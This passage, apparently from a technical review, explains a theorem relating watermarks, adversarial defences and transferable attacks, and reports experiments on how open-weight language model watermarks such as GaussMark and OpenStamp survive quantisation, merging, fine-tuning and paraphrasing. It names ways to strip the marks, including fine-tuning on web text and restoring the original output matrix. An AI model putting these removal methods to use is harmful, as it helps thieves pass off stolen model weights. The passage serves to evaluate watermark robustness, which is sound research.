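Głuch and colleagues build this requirement into their definition. They study tasks with yes-or-no answers in which two parties, Alice and Bob, have limited computing power. Let e be the acceptable error rate, for example 1%. Their theorem says that every task of this kind that a network can learn admits at least one of three things:

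- **A watermark.** Alice trains a model with an error rate of at most e and prepares secret test questions. Bob has the model but can't distinguish these questions from ordinary ones, and whatever he does, he answers more than 2e of them wrongly. Someone with Alice's resources who trained independently could keep within 2e.
- **An adversarial defence.** Bob trains an accurate model and shows it to Alice, who sends questions meant to fool it. Bob either notices the attack or answers with an error rate of at most 7e, and he doesn't raise the alarm over ordinary questions.
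- **A transferable attack.** Alice sends questions that look ordinary but make Bob answer more than 2e of them wrongly, even though he can train any model his resources allow and has never seen hers.

The proof sets up a game in which Alice tries to mark a model and Bob tries to remove the mark. One side's gain is the other's loss, and both players choose among all programs up to a certain size. There is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If Bob does well with his, he can turn it into a defence by training a model, running his removal strategy on incoming questions, and raising an alarm if the strategy detects an attack or disagrees with the model too often. If Alice does well with hers, she has a watermark if someone with her resources could answer her questions correctly, and a transferable attack otherwise.

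In this framework, the mark consists of mistakes, so removing it would improve the model slightly. The guarantee against removal covers only removers with very little computing power. If learning the task takes resources S, the watermark is secure against removers with less than about √S, reduced further by a logarithmic factor. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. The square root of that is about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, enough for the model to read fewer than 60 tokens. The theorem isn't about language models, so this is only an analogy, but any real attempt at fine-tuning would far exceed such a limit.

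The theorem also doesn't guarantee a watermark for any particular task. Głuch and colleagues prove that a defence always exists for tasks whose possible rules are simple enough to learn from a moderate number of examples, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of these tasks also have a watermark, because the defender in the proof has far more computing power than the remover. To show that transferable attacks exist, they construct a task in which half the examples are encrypted. The attacker sends encrypted questions close to the border between "yes" and "no", where Bob's model is least reliable. Because the questions are encrypted, Bob can't see that they are unusual.

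In practice, trigger marks require secrecy about the kind of input used as well as the particular triggers. Many schemes don't meet this requirement because they use strange strings or abstract pictures.

### Open-weight watermarks after fine-tuning

Gloaguen and colleagues compared the marks designed by Christ and colleagues with several others in Llama 2 7B. GaussMark adds random noise to weights inside the network, and its detector checks whether shifting the weights in the direction of that noise makes a text more likely. The owner creates the distilled watermark by training a model to imitate the text watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The table gives the share of 200-token texts that each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

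| Change to the model | Random output biases | GaussMark | Distilled watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantisation (NF4) | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 93% | 68% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 51% | 66% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 48% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 23% | 29% | 22% |

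Quantisation is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, so it also keeps the mark. Fine-tuning on web text nearly removed all three marks with no visible loss of quality, as the perplexity of the models' text fell slightly. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't run benchmarks on the fine-tuned models, so there is some doubt about whether the models lost any capabilities.

An owner with many texts from a suspect model could still detect what remains of the mark, because the test would flag about 5 of 100 texts from an unmarked model and about 23 of 100 from the model with random biases.

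*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) is an attempt to design a mark that lasts longer. It adds an offset to the output matrix, which converts the hidden vector into logits. The offset first maps the hidden vector to a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. It then selects a mixture from 254 secret lists, each containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and raises the logits of the tokens on those lists. The favoured tokens therefore change with the subject, which makes them harder to discover than a single fixed list. To test a text, the owner compares its probability under the marked and original models.

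The mark had no detectable effect on three benchmarks of reasoning and reading comprehension. The next table gives detection rates for Llama 2 7B at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last two columns give the rates after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies.

| Mark | Unchanged model | 4-bit quantisation | Fine-tuned, news text | Fine-tuned, replies to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
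| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Random output biases | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Distilled watermark | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 30.1% |

The marks mostly survived in news text but weakened in the kind of text the model had just been fine-tuned to write. In Mistral 7B, detection in replies to instructions fell to 45.4% for OpenStamp and 58.9% for the random biases. This fine-tuning was an easy test for both marks because it did not change the output layer, where they are stored.

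Bakshi and colleagues then simulated a deliberate attempt to remove the marks by fine-tuning the marked models on web text for up to 2,500 steps, this time including the output matrix. All four marks weakened, though OpenStamp stayed the most detectable in both Llama and Mistral. The attack used about 60 million tokens, or 0.003% of the tokens used in Llama 2's original training, so a thief could easily continue for longer.

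Another attack replaced the output matrix with random numbers and retrained only that matrix. After 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. But this attack discards a nearly correct matrix, so the result is weak evidence of how much retraining a more careful removal would need.

The erasure theorem guarantees that a good eraser exists, but one round of paraphrasing is evidently not good enough. After another model reworded the marked texts, the OpenStamp detector still caught 90.7% of those from Llama and 79.1% of those from Mistral.

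Owners can also make marks more durable by putting more work into planting them. In a small GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues planted the distilled watermark with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector caught 91% of texts instead of 66%. After as many steps on web text, it caught 84% instead of 73%. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a text watermark that survived every merging method tested, with no loss of performance before merging.

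None of these models satisfies the assumptions of the unremovability theorem. Web text gave the attacker information about the original's word frequencies, which the theorem assumes the attacker lacks, and the fine-tuning changed much more than the output biases. OpenStamp has no such proof and works only while the original output matrix stays secret, so Bakshi and colleagues say the method doesn't suit models whose original weights are already public. These include Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the two models in their main experiments. A thief could remove the mark from either model by copying the original output matrix back in, with no training and no loss of skill.
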